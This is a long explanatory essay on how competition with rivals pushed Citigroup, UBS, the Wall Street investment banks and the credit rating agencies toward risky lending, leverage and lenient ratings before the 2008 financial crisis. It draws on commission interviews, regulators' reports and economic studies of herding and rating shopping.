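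In the summer of 2007 Timothy Geithner, who then led the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, held a dinner for the heads of almost all the big banks and securities firms. Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary, also attended, and he recalled in his memoir that Prince asked whether the regulators could order the banks not to take all these risks. Prince confirmed this to the commission and said he had been talking about loans to private-equity firms. Paulson dated the dinner to 26 June, which would be 13 days before Prince told a newspaper that Citigroup was "still dancing".

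Prince gave more specific reasons at a public hearing in April 2010. Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince Confirms That Risky Behavior Drives Out Prudent* (2010) quotes a press report in which he said Citigroup could have lost market share or key employees by holding back. He said a bank couldn't tell its bankers it wasn't going to participate and expect any of them to stay. Bankers can leave for a rival at any time and take their clients with them, so a bank that holds back for a year may have little business left when it returns. Bill Thomas, the commission's vice-chairman, compared Prince to a lemming.

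A bank could want to lend and also want someone to stop it. Suppose a bank will make $400 million from buyout loans if the market holds up for another year, and lose $1.6 billion if it doesn't. Lending makes money on average only if the chance of a collapse is below 20%. But if sitting out alone would lose the bank $400 million worth of staff and clients, it will keep lending until the chance of a collapse reaches 40%. At 30%, lending costs the bank $200 million on average, while sitting out alone costs it $400 million. A rule that keeps every bank out costs it nothing, because its staff and clients can't leave for a bank that is still lending. The bank will therefore lend and also ask for the rule.

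This is a competitive trap, and it fits Prince's account much better than an information cascade does. Prince thought the terms were bad for every bank that accepted them, and he asked for a common rule, which a bank in a cascade would have seen no need for. A wish for profit doesn't explain why he would ask regulators to restrain a profitable business, though it could explain why he followed his rivals, since Citigroup had just had the best six months in its 200-year history.

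Both accounts of the dinner date from after the crisis, when Prince had an obvious interest in seeming far-sighted. But Paulson had no such interest, and his account matches Prince's quite closely. Prince's claim about losing staff has weaker support, because he made it three years later under hostile questioning. In March he had told the commission's staff only that he had "a number of reasons".

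Prince also seems to have been much surer that the loans were poor than of when trouble would come. In July he expected liquidity to last, and other firms' behaviour may well have reassured him that it would. While investors kept buying, Citigroup could sell the loans on, whether or not they were sound. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission quoted minutes of a 2007 meeting of bank supervisors, according to which senior managers at one firm "did not fully appreciate" the market risk of the buyout loans they were preparing to sell. The quoted minutes don't name the firm, but if it was Citigroup, its managers underestimated how much they could lose on loans that their chief executive already disliked.

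By 15 August, Prince was much gloomier. He wrote to Citigroup's board that the state of the credit markets was probably worse than anything the directors had read. He named two problems, leveraged lending and subprime, and said Citigroup was less exposed to subprime.

"Impossible" was probably too strong a word, since Prince had kept another part of Citigroup out of a booming market for years. He also spoke as if the bank had to either keep lending as it was or leave the market, but a bank can also make fewer loans, or give up a few deals to get better terms on the rest. In his interview with the commission's staff, he didn't mention trying either.

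### The mortgages Citigroup wouldn't make

In April 2007 Prince gave a speech in Los Angeles criticising the sale of "very exotic mortgage products" to people they clearly didn't suit. He later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had mainly meant pay-option mortgages like Countrywide's and other loans on which the debt could grow. He objected that such loans relied on rising house prices instead of the borrower's ability to pay. He said Citigroup's American consumer business had refused to make them and lost revenue for several years as a result.

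Prince held to this policy when Tom Maheras, co-head of the investment bank, proposed buying Ameriquest, the big subprime lender. Maheras thought the mortgage market was in a temporary dip and that Ameriquest's offices and trained staff would be valuable once the market recovered. Prince recalled approving the purchase only on condition that Ameriquest stop making exotic loans from the day Citigroup bought it. Later in the same interview he said he had turned the deal down, so his memory of such decisions may not be very reliable.

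It isn't obvious why Prince could hold out in mortgages if he couldn't in buyout lending. One likely reason is that the consumer business kept the loans it made. Prince acknowledged that a lender that keeps its loans has to care more about their quality than one that sells them all. Losing business was probably also less dangerous for a consumer lender with many small customers. It could turn down one borrower without losing the next, whereas an investment bank that refused a private-equity firm might lose all that firm's later deals and the bankers who handled them.

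Even so, the policy may have had lasting costs. In 2008 Prince warned Vikram Pandit, his successor, that the consumer group had significantly underperformed for a number of years. He didn't say how much of this was due to the mortgages it had turned away.

Citigroup's investment bank, meanwhile, gave other mortgage lenders warehouse lines, which are short-term credit that a lender uses to fund new mortgages until it can sell them. The commission's interviewer showed Prince a list of these lines and said they initially totaled more than $11 billion. The borrowers included Ameriquest and New Century, another subprime lender. Prince said he hadn't known about the lines until near the end of his time at Citigroup, and that financing lenders who made exotic loans went against his policy. One of his lawyers pointed out that each line came with an agreement specifying which loans it could fund,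 so the list doesn't prove that Citigroup financed exotic ones.

The investment bank also packaged subprime mortgages from other lenders into securities, as Prince told the board in his August letter. He didn't object to trading securities already on the market, but he became less comfortable the closer Citigroup got to making the loans. Yet he couldn't tell the commission's staff whether turning other lenders' mortgages into securities was closer to making the loans than buying such securities for a CDO was. So while Citigroup's consumer business gave up revenue by refusing to make exotic mortgages, its investment bank could still earn money from the lenders that made them instead.

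### The tranches Citigroup left out of a total

A third unit of Citigroup, the desk that created CDOs, kept many of the CDOs' super senior tranches. In a June 2007 presentation to the SEC on its subprime exposure, Citigroup reported that the desk's open position in these tranches was $14.6 billion. It left this amount out of the presentation's totals because the rating agencies put the chance of default below 0.01%. Prince's lawyer stressed that these totals applied only to the presentation and were not Citigroup's own figures for the whole company.

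Prince told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he first learned in September 2007 that Citigroup owned super senior tranches. He remembered Maheras mentioning them at a regular Monday meeting of senior managers in the middle of the month. The emails suggest it was a little earlier. On 9 September Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who sat on Citigroup's board, wrote to Prince that Maheras had reportedly failed to give a clear answer about the super seniors at a recent meeting.

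Prince said Maheras insisted until his last day at the bank, in October, that Citigroup would "never" lose a penny on them. The chief financial officer and the chief risk officer were more cautious. Prince also recalled colleagues telling him that house prices would have to fall by 30% nationwide before Citigroup had problems, which hadn't happened since the Great Depression.

Prince said that hearing about the tranches sooner wouldn't have changed anything. He would have seen no cause for concern in a bank with $2 trillion of assets holding $40 billion of top-rated securities, which was only 2% of the total. But a 20% fall in their value would cost $8 billion, and Prince put Citigroup's profits at about $5 billion a quarter. A position that large was safe only if the chance of a loss was tiny.

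One Friday in late October, Prince went home expecting a loss of perhaps a few hundred million dollars on the CDO business. Over the weekend the chief financial officer called to say the loss would be about $8 billion. Prince offered his resignation, and 4 November was his last day as chief executive. That day, Citigroup disclosed $55 billion of subprime exposure, including the super senior tranches. At the beginning of October, it had given a figure of just under $13 billion.

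The CDO desk wasn't in the same position as the buyout lenders. Its managers believed the tranches were safe, and nothing in the interview suggests they kept them for fear of losing clients. There is also little evidence of a cascade. Prince said almost everyone in the industry, including the rating agencies and regulators, had believed the tranches were safe, but banks that relied on the same ratings could all have reached that view without watching one another. Prince didn't know whether the desk had tried and failed to sell the tranches or had kept them because they seemed so safe.

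He did describe one case of Citigroup learning from a rival's choice. When trading in the tranches dried up, its staff had to estimate their value with several models. One competitor had announced a large write-down, so they inferred from it which model the competitor must have used, and considered that model too. Such an inference can start a cascade, but this one came after the losses had begun and gave Citigroup a reason for caution.

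If Prince's memory is right, he asked regulators to stop the lending he was worried about. But the loss that ended his career came from super senior tranches he didn't know Citigroup owned, and a common limit on buyout loans would not have covered them. If regulators had proposed a limit on the tranches in June 2007, he would probably have seen little point in it.

### The limit on buyout lending, six years later

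In March 2013 American regulators issued guidance that resembled what Prince had asked for. It came from the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. They were worried that leveraged lending was growing fast, that unregulated investors were taking a larger part in it and that lending standards were slipping. All of this reminded them of the mortgage market before the crisis, according to Kim, Plosser and Santos (2016), in *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?*

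Kim and her colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that banks did cut back and that the largest ones cut back most. Their later study, *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (2018), found that this happened only after supervisors clarified the guidance, which they did by publishing answers to frequently asked questions in November 2014. The delay makes sense if each bank was afraid of being the only one to comply, since a vague rule gives a cautious bank little assurance that its rivals will cut back too. But banks may also have been slow because they didn't know what the rule required.

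As banks cut back, non-banks (lenders that don't take deposits and that bank supervisors don't oversee) made more of these loans. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Bank Report Examines the Effects of US Leveraged Lending Guidance* says that their volume nearly doubled from the years before the guidance. They made more loans but not larger ones, which suggests that they couldn't fully replace the banks. The non-banks also borrowed more from banks, possibly to fund the new lending. Citigroup had done something similar when its consumer business refused to make exotic mortgages while its investment bank lent to mortgage companies.

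It is less clear whether the guidance made the financial system safer. According to Mondaq's summary, it did not reduce risk in the banking sector overall, but Kim and colleagues said only that its success in achieving its broader aim was uncertain. They did not find that non-banks had laxer lending policies than banks. A bank that lends to a non-bank may also be better protected than one that makes the buyout loan itself. For example, a non-bank might fund a $100 million loan with $60 million from a bank and $40 million of its own. If the bank has first claim on the loan, it loses nothing until the loan has lost 40% of its value.

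The guidance eased the problem Prince had described, because a bank that cut back had less reason to fear losing business to other large banks. But the bank could still lose business to lenders the guidance didn't cover. A limit on all banks solves the problem only if most of the competition comes from other banks, as Prince seems to have thought it did in 2007.

The OCC and the FDIC withdrew from the guidance on 5 December 2025, as the OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025) announced. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025) reports that they called it "overly restrictive" and said it had contributed to banks' loss of market share to non-banks. They replaced it with eight general points for banks to consider. The two agencies treated the move to non-banks as a reason to loosen the limit on banks. They could instead have asked for a limit on non-banks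 too, but that would probably have required new powers.

The OCC and FDIC withdrew their 2013 guidance on leveraged loans but left open the possibility of issuing a revised version, according to American Banker's *OCC, FDIC scrap 2013 post-crisis leveraged-loan guidance*. The Federal Reserve had not withdrawn its own version when Mayer Brown published *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* in December 2025, though the law firm thought it was unclear whether that version had any legal force.

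## How UBS and the Wall Street investment banks measured themselves against rivals

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, repeatedly turned down the kind of buyout lending that Prince thought no big bank could refuse. But it still lost far more than most of its competitors, because it was trying to catch up with them in mortgage securities. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the regulator's summary of its investigation, UBS wrote down its assets by about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. UBS (2010) later told its shareholders that only Citibank and Merrill Lynch had lost more. In October 2008 the Swiss National Bank agreed to take over up to $60 billion of UBS's securities, and the Swiss government put 6 billion francs of capital into the bank.

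### The consultant's comparison

In 2005 outside consultants helped UBS review its fixed-income business, which traded bonds, currencies and securities made from loans. UBS described the review in an April 2008 report to shareholders, and the finance blog The Recapitulator (2008) reprinted the passage. Fixed income was further behind its competitors than any of the investment bank's other businesses. Its revenue from bonds, interest rates and currencies had fallen since 2004, and it had slipped down the league tables that rank banks by revenue.

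One consultant compared UBS in each product with a "composite leader", defined as the top three firms in that product. The consultant found gaps in credit, commodities and securitised products, and recommended that UBS invest in certain areas to close the most important gaps, including the one in subprime mortgage securities.

A composite of this kind can set a standard that no real bank meets. Suppose UBS has six rivals and there are two products. Three rivals earn $3 billion from mortgages and $1 billion from currencies, and the other three earn the reverse, so each earns $4 billion in total. The composite leader earns $3 billion from each product, or $6 billion in total. A bank that earns $2 billion from each product earns as much in total as each rival, but the comparison shows it $1 billion behind in both. If it tries to close both gaps, it will take on the specialities of all six rivals.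 UBS really was growing more slowly than its peers, but the method probably made the gap look wider.

The comparison also measured revenue without accounting for the risk taken to earn it. A rival might earn an extra $500 million a year from securities that have a one in ten chance each year of losing $8 billion. It would lose an average of $300 million a year, but in most years the loss would not occur and the rival would rank higher. UBS acknowledged that the consultant's review had not considered whether the bank could bear the risk of the recommended products.

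UBS had created part of the gap itself. In the summer of 2005 it moved much of its fixed-income business into a new subsidiary, Dillon Read Capital Management. At the end of that year UBS decided to rebuild the same business inside the investment bank, because it wanted to be among the world's best banks in fixed income too, but many of the specialists had already left for the subsidiary. UBS shut the subsidiary in May 2007, and the regulator attributed about 22% of the bank's write-downs, or $9.4 billion, to the subsidiary's strategies.

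How much the race to catch up contributed is open to dispute. In 2008 UBS told shareholders that it had found no "fundamental flaw" in its objectives, Lanka Business Online reported, and it put more of the blame on how it had carried them out. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission was more critical, finding that the pressure to stop losing ground to competitors had created a climate in which several other things went wrong. It also noted that the board had set ambitious targets for the investment bank's position against its rivals while keeping a conservative appetite for risk. Euromoney's *There’s only one lesson to learn from UBS* attributed this combination to wishful thinking by senior managers, who had let themselves be convinced they could close the gap without taking more risk.

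### The loans UBS turned down

The board's conservatism had some effect. UBS repeatedly rejected its investment bankers' requests for higher risk limits and for approval of particular leveraged-finance deals, and some staff complained that this conflicted with the growth targets. Since losing heavily on commercial mortgages in Switzerland in the 1990s, UBS had also strictly preferred securities, which it expected to sell quickly, to loans it might not be able to sell.

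So UBS could resist following its rivals where its own history had made it wary. This is some evidence against Prince's claim that a big bank couldn't hold back from buyout loans on its own. But UBS rejected only some deals and stayed in the market, and it is hard to know what the refusals cost it.

But UBS had learned in the 1990s to be wary of loans that were hard to sell, and mortgage securities looked easy to sell. They were an obvious choice for a bank that wanted to match its competitors' revenue without holding loans.

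### Why UBS held $50 billion of super senior tranches

When UBS created a CDO, it sold most of the tranches to investors but kept the super senior one. Super senior tranches paid so little interest that outside buyers didn't want them. UBS could borrow cheaply because of its high credit rating, and it passed the money on to its trading desks without charging more for riskier uses. The desk that created CDOs could therefore make a small profit on tranches that other investors turned down. By the time the crisis began, the desk held about $50 billion of them.

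A position like this has to be very large to be worth holding. If the tranches paid 0.2% a year more than the cost of funding them, a $50 billion position would earn $100 million a year. UBS wrote down its super senior tranches by $21.7 billion, which would be 217 years of that income.

Most of this risk did not appear in the reports senior managers read. The bank's main risk measure, value at risk, estimates how much a trading position could lose in all but the worst cases. Because the tranches had top ratings, the model treated them as adding almost no risk. UBS also left out positions it considered fully hedged, even though some hedges covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. If a $10 billion position with 4% cover falls by 30%, the hedge pays $400 million and the bank loses $2.6 billion on a position its reports showed as having no risk. A simple ceiling on position size would have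 caught this, but most businesses at the bank had none.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission concluded that the people who built up these positions believed the bank was well protected. It found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn bigger bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and looked away. Staff who lost billions have an obvious reason to say they thought they were safe, but the commission also cited their actions. They added super senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, when the market was already getting worse, and considered asking for higher limits to hold even more.

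This is good evidence, though not conclusive. UBS admitted in 2010 that its pay system had rewarded revenue without properly accounting for risk, and had not distinguished skill from the advantage of cheap funding. A trader paid that way has little reason to look for flaws in a profitable position, so he could sincerely believe it was safe without having examined it carefully enough.

UBS had better information from its own fixed-income research group, which worked separately from the traders. The group gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" and published a lot of material suggesting that the subprime market was deteriorating. So UBS was warning clients about new subprime loans while its CDO desk kept more securities made from them. But the analysts did not expect the deterioration to affect top-rated securities, so they did not warn about the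 tranches that did the most damage.

UBS neglected its own evidence, as a firm in an information cascade does, but it seems to have done so because it trusted the rating and the hedges and believed the desk could sell all $50 billion at short notice. None of these reasons depended on what other banks were buying. The regulator added that virtually every other firm in the market had made the same mistakes, which could easily happen if they all trusted the same ratings.

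The commission found that in the third quarter of 2006 some competitors had already started to cut back their securitisation and limit their exposure to American housing. UBS's fixed-income managers also saw signs of trouble in the housing market, but remained convinced that their own strategies carried little risk. In a paper dated the end of May 2007, they still expected considerable growth in securitisation and thought it would require much higher risk limits. Managers who had accepted the risk only because their competitors did should have become more nervous as those competitors withdrew.

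However, UBS may have drawn false comfort from its rivals. Towards the end of the boom, the CDO business worked only as long as banks such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to keep the unattractive top tranches themselves. UBS's managers regarded this willingness as a normal part of a successful business and didn't see that the market might dry up without it. With several big banks keeping these tranches, it would have been easy to overlook how few outside investors wanted them at the prices offered.

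UBS therefore seems to have taken its rivals' revenue as evidence that mortgage securities were a business worth having, and ratings and models as evidence that the securities were safe. Better information about the risk might well have stopped UBS, whereas it would not have stopped Countrywide if the SEC's allegations are right. But UBS probably would not have pursued the business on that scale without comparing itself with the leaders.

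### Leverage at Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch

A bank can also raise its returns by borrowing more, and the American investment banks borrowed heavily. The table gives each bank's leverage at the end of its financial year, calculated from the total assets and shareholders' equity in its published accounts and rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Year | Merrill Lynch | Lehman Brothers | Bear Stearns |
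|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 19 | 24 | 27 |
| 2006 | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| 2007 | 32 | 31 | 34 |

All three ratios rose each year, as one would expect if the banks were matching one another, but they were still quite far apart in 2005 and 2006. Merrill Lynch could have borrowed much more before reaching Bear Stearns's level, but was slow to do so. The ratios came close together only in 2007.

Much of that late convergence came from shrinking capital rather than a decision to borrow more. Merrill Lynch's assets grew from about $841 billion to $1,020 billion in 2007, while its equity fell from about $39 billion to $32 billion, largely because of losses on mortgage securities. If its equity had stayed at $39 billion, its leverage would have been about 26. More than half of the rise from 22 to 32 therefore came from the fall in equity, which can make a bank look as if it has copied an aggressive rival.

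### How Lehman raised its limits

There is more evidence of deliberate choice at Lehman Brothers. Lehman's *SEC Risk Appetite, Risk Equity Review for CSE* (2005), a presentation to its regulator, defined the bank's risk appetite as the revenue it was "prepared to lose" in a year. The bank calculated this figure at 95% confidence, so if its model was right, losses would exceed the figure in about one year out of 20. Lehman raised its limit on this measure from $2.3 billion for 2006 to $3.3 billion for 2007 and $4 billion for 2008.

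After Lehman failed, the bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate. According to The Economist (2010), he found that Lehman had repeatedly increased its risk appetite to pursue growth and routinely ignored its limits on the size of single leveraged loans. The bank's stress tests left out many of the assets that were hardest to sell. For several months in 2007, the directors did not know that Lehman had exceeded its own limit.

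The Los Angeles Times' *Lehman's collapse was all its own fault* describes how Lehman raised its limit on risky holdings when they outgrew it. According to Financial Training Partners, a training firm that reproduced figures from the examiner's report, Lehman's less liquid assets doubled from $86.9 billion at the end of 2006 to $174.6 billion in early 2008. During the credit freeze, one executive reminded a colleague by email that a bank has limits on concentration because "markets do seize up."

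It isn't clear that anyone at Lehman justified the higher limits by citing rivals' ratios. Valukas emphasised growth as the reason. A bank can want to grow because its competitors are growing, but that is different from arguing that Lehman could go to 29 because Bear Stearns had. CNNMoney (2010) reported that Valukas blamed a business model that rewarded excessive risk and leverage, which could have led Lehman to raise its limits even if it had ignored other banks.

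One of his findings counts fairly strongly against herding, at least in 2007. As the subprime crisis developed, Lehman consciously chose to "double down", hoping to profit from a counter-cyclical strategy of buying while others sold, according to International Business Times' *As crisis grew, Lehman exceeded own risk limits*. It kept taking new business even after its executives had begun to understand how much risk the bank was carrying. Lehman may have joined the boom partly to keep up with its rivals, but its last and most damaging expansion looks more like a bet that the market was too pessimistic.

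By 2008 comparisons with rivals were now pushing banks to reduce leverage, because investors and regulators wanted it lower. Lehman responded partly with an accounting device called Repo 105. It handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash it received, agreed to take them back soon afterwards, and removed them from its balance sheet in the meantime. stories.finance's *Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did* puts the amount removed at $50 billion at the end of each of the first two quarters of 2008. At the end of May Lehman reported $639 billion of assets and $26.3 billion of equity, an assets-to-equity ratio of 24.3. Adding back the $50 billion gives 26.2. A rival that used the published ratio as a benchmark would have underestimated Lehman's leverage.

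### Did a 2004 rule let the banks borrow more?

A popular explanation for the investment banks' leverage is a 2004 rule change, not competition with rivals. In April of that year the SEC amended its net capital rule, which sets the minimum capital for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves and their customers. The five largest investment banks could now use their own models to calculate how much capital their broker-dealers needed. In return, the SEC would supervise each bank's entire corporate group.

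Lee Pickard, a former SEC official, argued in 2008 that this had removed a limit of about 12 to 1 on the banks' borrowing, and many newspapers and economists repeated the claim. It would be a simple explanation for why the banks had leverage of around 30 to 1 when they got into trouble.

But the old rule had not held the investment banks to 12 to 1. At the end of 2003, Lehman's leverage was already about 24 to 1 and Bear Stearns's was about 28 to 1. Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC's division of trading and markets, explained in a 2009 speech that the large broker-dealers had long used a different test, based on what their customers owed them. The rule also applied only to the broker-dealers, whereas the well-known ratios of around 30 were for the whole groups that owned them. In *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined four of the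 five banks and found that three had leverage of 28 to 1 or more at the end of their 1998 financial year, higher than at the end of 2006.

The rule could still have made some difference. The SEC expected the new method to reduce broker-dealers' capital deductions for possible losses by about 40% on average, which could have freed capital for other parts of the group. The SEC's supervision may also have reassured lenders without doing much to restrain the banks. These effects are hard to measure, but they are much smaller than the effect of abolishing a 12-to-1 limit would have been. The rule also applied to all five banks, yet their leverage continued to differ.

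### Do banks copy one another's funding?

A few banks can't show how common copying was, so economists have looked for it in the accounts of many banks. But banks often change together without influencing one another. Suppose ten banks each keep 20% of their assets in cash and other things they can sell quickly. Short-term borrowing then becomes cheap, and each bank decides separately that 15% is enough. A study that compares each bank with the average of the other nine will show that they all changed by the same amount, even if none of them looked at the others.

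Even when banks do influence each other, it happens in both directions, so we can't tell from their similarity which one influenced the other. To find out, researchers need something that changed one bank's choice and affected its rivals only through that choice.

Diana Bonfim and Moshe Kim tried to separate copying from shared conditions in *Liquidity Risk in Banking* (2012), a study of European and North American banks in the years around the crisis. They looked at how banks funded themselves and how much they held in easily sold assets. They predicted what each bank's peers would do from those peers' own characteristics, then tested whether the bank followed the predicted behavior. With this method, they found significant herding only among the largest banks.

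The method works only if the peers' characteristics affect the bank solely through the peers' choices, which is a strong assumption. For example, if a country's banks are all growing quickly because its economy is booming, the peers' growth also reflects the conditions that the bank itself faces.

In *Strategic Liquidity Mismatch and Financial Sector Stability* (2019), André Silva studied how far banks in developed countries used short-term funding to hold assets that were hard to sell. His method relied on banks having overlapping but different sets of competitors. A French bank may compete at home with the subsidiary of a Spanish group, and that group also responds to banks in Spain that the French bank may never encounter. If a change among the banks in Spain reaches the French bank only through the subsidiary, the French bank is more likely to be responding to its rival. This test is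 less exposed to purely local conditions than a simple comparison would be, but a shock that hits France and Spain together could still distort its results.

Silva found that banks responded to their competitors, and that riskier banks did so most, mainly through the assets they held. Banks imitated competitors taking more liquidity risk but not those taking less, and this imitation made both individual banks and the system more likely to fail.

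This asymmetry is difficult to explain if banks were mainly learning from one another about what was safe, because a rival that becomes more cautious may also know something. In the three-firm example, a refusal was even more influential than a launch. The asymmetry fits better if banks feared earning lower returns than their competitors, since a cautious rival doesn't take customers from other banks. It could also mean that banks expected a rescue if they failed together. Bonfim and Kim's result for the largest banks would also fit this explanation, because governments were most likely to save those banks. But the largest banks also competed most directly for the same clients and staff, so the result doesn't show which motive was behind it.

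## How the rating agencies loosened their standards together

UBS, Citigroup and many other buyers of mortgage securities took a top rating as evidence that a security was safe. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issued nearly all of those ratings. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, cites accounts that the three agencies issued about 98% of all credit ratings and collected 90% of the industry's revenue. Banks chose and paid the agencies, so the agencies had to compete for the banks' business.

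### Why a strict agency lost the job

Investors originally paid for ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, link the end of that system in the early 1970s to cheap photocopying, which let subscribers pass ratings on. The agencies began charging issuers, the firms that sell the securities, and published the ratings free. The fee for a typical CDO was about $500,000, according to Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*

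An investment bank usually handled the rating on the issuer's behalf. Griffin and Tang (2009) explain in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they could often predict a rating before asking for it. If the bank then disagreed with the agency's analysts, it could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency. Investors generally wanted two ratings, so a bank could do without one of the three agencies.

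Suppose a bank has a $1 billion pool of loans. Agency A will give its top grade, AAA, to a tranche if the tranches below it can absorb losses of 20% of the pool. Agency B requires 25%. The bank can sell $800 million of AAA securities under A's rule and $750 million under B's. If AAA investors accept 5% interest and investors in the lower tranches want 7%, the extra $50 million of AAA saves the bank $1 million a year, so it would choose A even if B charged nothing. If the bank needs two ratings, it will look for a third agency that accepts 20%, and B must match A or lose the fee. If losses later reach 23% of the pool, long after A has collected its fee, A's AAA tranche will lose $30 million that B's larger cushion would have absorbed.

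Eric Kolchinsky, who ran a Moody's team that rated CDOs, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker hired another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

### Moody's complaint about its rivals

In September 2007 Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, told his managing directors what he thought had gone wrong. Congressional investigators obtained the transcript, and *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* (2009) quotes it in the record of an October 2008 hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. McDaniel said that in 2004 and 2005 Fitch and S&P "went nuts" over the lower tranches of mortgage deals and rated everything investment grade, the only grades many institutions may buy. He said Moody's had declined to rate some of these tranches and tried to warn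 the market that they didn't deserve the grade, but no one cared "because the machine just kept going".

In the three-firm example, one refusal was enough to make every later firm refuse. Moody's refusals probably had so little effect because many buyers needed a rating mainly to satisfy regulations. Rules for banks, insurers and pension funds used ratings to limit what they could hold or to set how much capital they needed, and S&P's rating satisfied those rules whatever Moody's thought. A refusal could only influence investors who wanted to know whether the tranche was safe.

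McDaniel was blunter with his board that October. He wrote that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality". Risk.net's *Rating agencies "sold their souls"* quotes his explanation that issuers gave the work to whichever agency demanded the smallest cushion for the highest rating. He warned that such competition, left unchecked, could endanger the whole financial system. Moody's had safeguards to stop its teams from lowering standards to win business, but he told the board that these did not solve the problem. He also admitted that bankers, issuers and investors constantly lobbied Moody's analysts, and that "sometimes we drink the Kool-Aid".

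McDaniel had reason to blame competitors, since Moody's own ratings were collapsing, but he was speaking privately to people who knew the business, and he criticised Moody's too. His account of S&P is harder to accept as it stands, because in a May 2004 email published as an exhibit by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, an S&P employee complained that S&P had just lost a huge mortgage deal to Moody's, apparently because S&P's criteria were stricter. People at each agency thus thought the other was the lax one at about the same time, and both may have been right about particular deals.

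Former Moody's employees said the company had come to care more about business than about accuracy. Jerome Fons, who worked there for 17 years, told the House hearing that the drive for market share had made the agencies willing participants in rating shopping. He traced the change at Moody's to the mid-1990s, when surveys showed how frustrated issuers were with the firm, and managers set out to make it friendlier. In the *Memorandum for the Record* of his interview with the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, he said many people thought the company was losing market share because of its mortgage model. Moody's updated the model in 2000, and the new version was supposedly less conservative.

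Fons also said that Moody's had let investment banks bully it. But he had no access to the loan files, and he had a grievance against Brian Clarkson, who ran the side of Moody's that rated mortgage securities. Fons said Clarkson had got him fired in August 2007.

Gary Witt, another former managing director, remembered a meeting at the end of 2007, when Moody's reputation was badly damaged. Barr (2010) reports in *Tunnel vision at Moody's and S&P* that management opened with a long discussion of how Moody's profit margin compared with S&P's. Someone eventually asked what the company was doing to restore its reputation, and the question seemed to surprise McDaniel.

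### What S&P's analysts wrote to one another

In December 2006 an S&P analyst called the CDO market a house of cards and hoped that everyone would be wealthy and retired before it fell. In April 2007 two other S&P analysts discussed a deal by instant message. One called it ridiculous and said S&P shouldn't be rating it. The other agreed that the model captured less than half the risk, but said that S&P rated every deal: "It could be structured by cows, and we would rate it." S&P went on to rate the deal.

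These analysts clearly weren't relying on Moody's judgement that the securities were safe, but a few messages don't show what most people at S&P believed. Griffin and Tang observed in 2009 that evidence of mishandling was mostly limited to a few embarrassing emails, out of more than two million that the SEC had examined. Deven Sharma, S&P's president, told the House hearing that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. He also said that virtually no one, including homeowners, regulators and investors, had anticipated what was happening. That may be true of the scale of the collapse, but the analysts doubted whether the model measured the risk at all.

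Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, described a failure that had less to do with rivals. S&P's staff had developed two better models of mortgage losses, based on 2.5 million and 10 million loans, but the company never used them. Raiter said one reason was that his group already rated 92% or more of the market in many periods, so a better model would have brought in no extra revenue. With that share, the group was also in little danger of losing customers. The issuers didn't reward S&P for accuracy, and its parent company wanted to keep costs down.

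Raiter also recalled asking in 2001 for data on the individual loans behind an early CDO. A manager replied that the request was "totally unreasonable", since most investors didn't have the data either, and told him to find a way to produce an estimate. Raiter's criticism would be more persuasive if he had made it sooner. In 2003, while still at S&P, he assured Congress that the agency's ratings were an effective and objective tool, as Risk.net pointed out.

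### Did issuers choose lenient agencies, or did agencies become lenient?

Ratings can become too generous even if no agency lowers its standards. Skreta and Veldkamp explained how with a 2009 model, summarised by Becker and Milbourn and by Griffin and colleagues. In the model, the agencies are honest but make different errors, and the issuer publishes only the rating it likes best.

Suppose the right cushion for a deal is 20%, and each agency is equally likely to estimate 17% or 23%, so each is right on average. If the issuer asks two agencies and uses the lower figure, it gets 17% three times out of four, and the average published cushion is 18.5%. If it asks three agencies, the average falls to 17.75%. More complex securities make the problem worse because they are harder to estimate. If the estimates are 14% or 26%, the average with two agencies is 17%. Investors who know how many agencies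 the issuer asked can correct for this, but those who take the published rating at face value will overpay.

In the model of Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), agencies instead choose whether to inflate ratings. An agency weighs the fee it can earn now against the damage to its reputation if investors find out, and it inflates more readily when many investors take ratings on trust. Suppose an inflated rating brings in $500,000 but carries a 3% chance of exposure, which would cost the agency all its future business, worth $20 million. The expected cost is $600,000, so the agency does better by rating honestly. If a new competitor takes half of that future business, the expected cost falls to $300,000 and inflating becomes more profitable. A boom has a similar effect if it makes exposure seem less likely.

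Griffin and colleagues call the first process rating shopping and the second rating catering. They tested the two on CDOs rated by Moody's, S&P or both.

| What they compared | Prediction if issuers only shop | Prediction if agencies also cater | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDOs with two ratings and CDOs with one | Two ratings mean a safer CDO | Two ratings mean nothing extra | Those with two defaulted more often |
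| An agency's departures from its own model | Unrelated to its rival's view | Upward when the rival is more lenient | Upward when the rival was more lenient |
| CDOs with larger upward departures | No worse than others | Larger later downgrades | Larger later downgrades |

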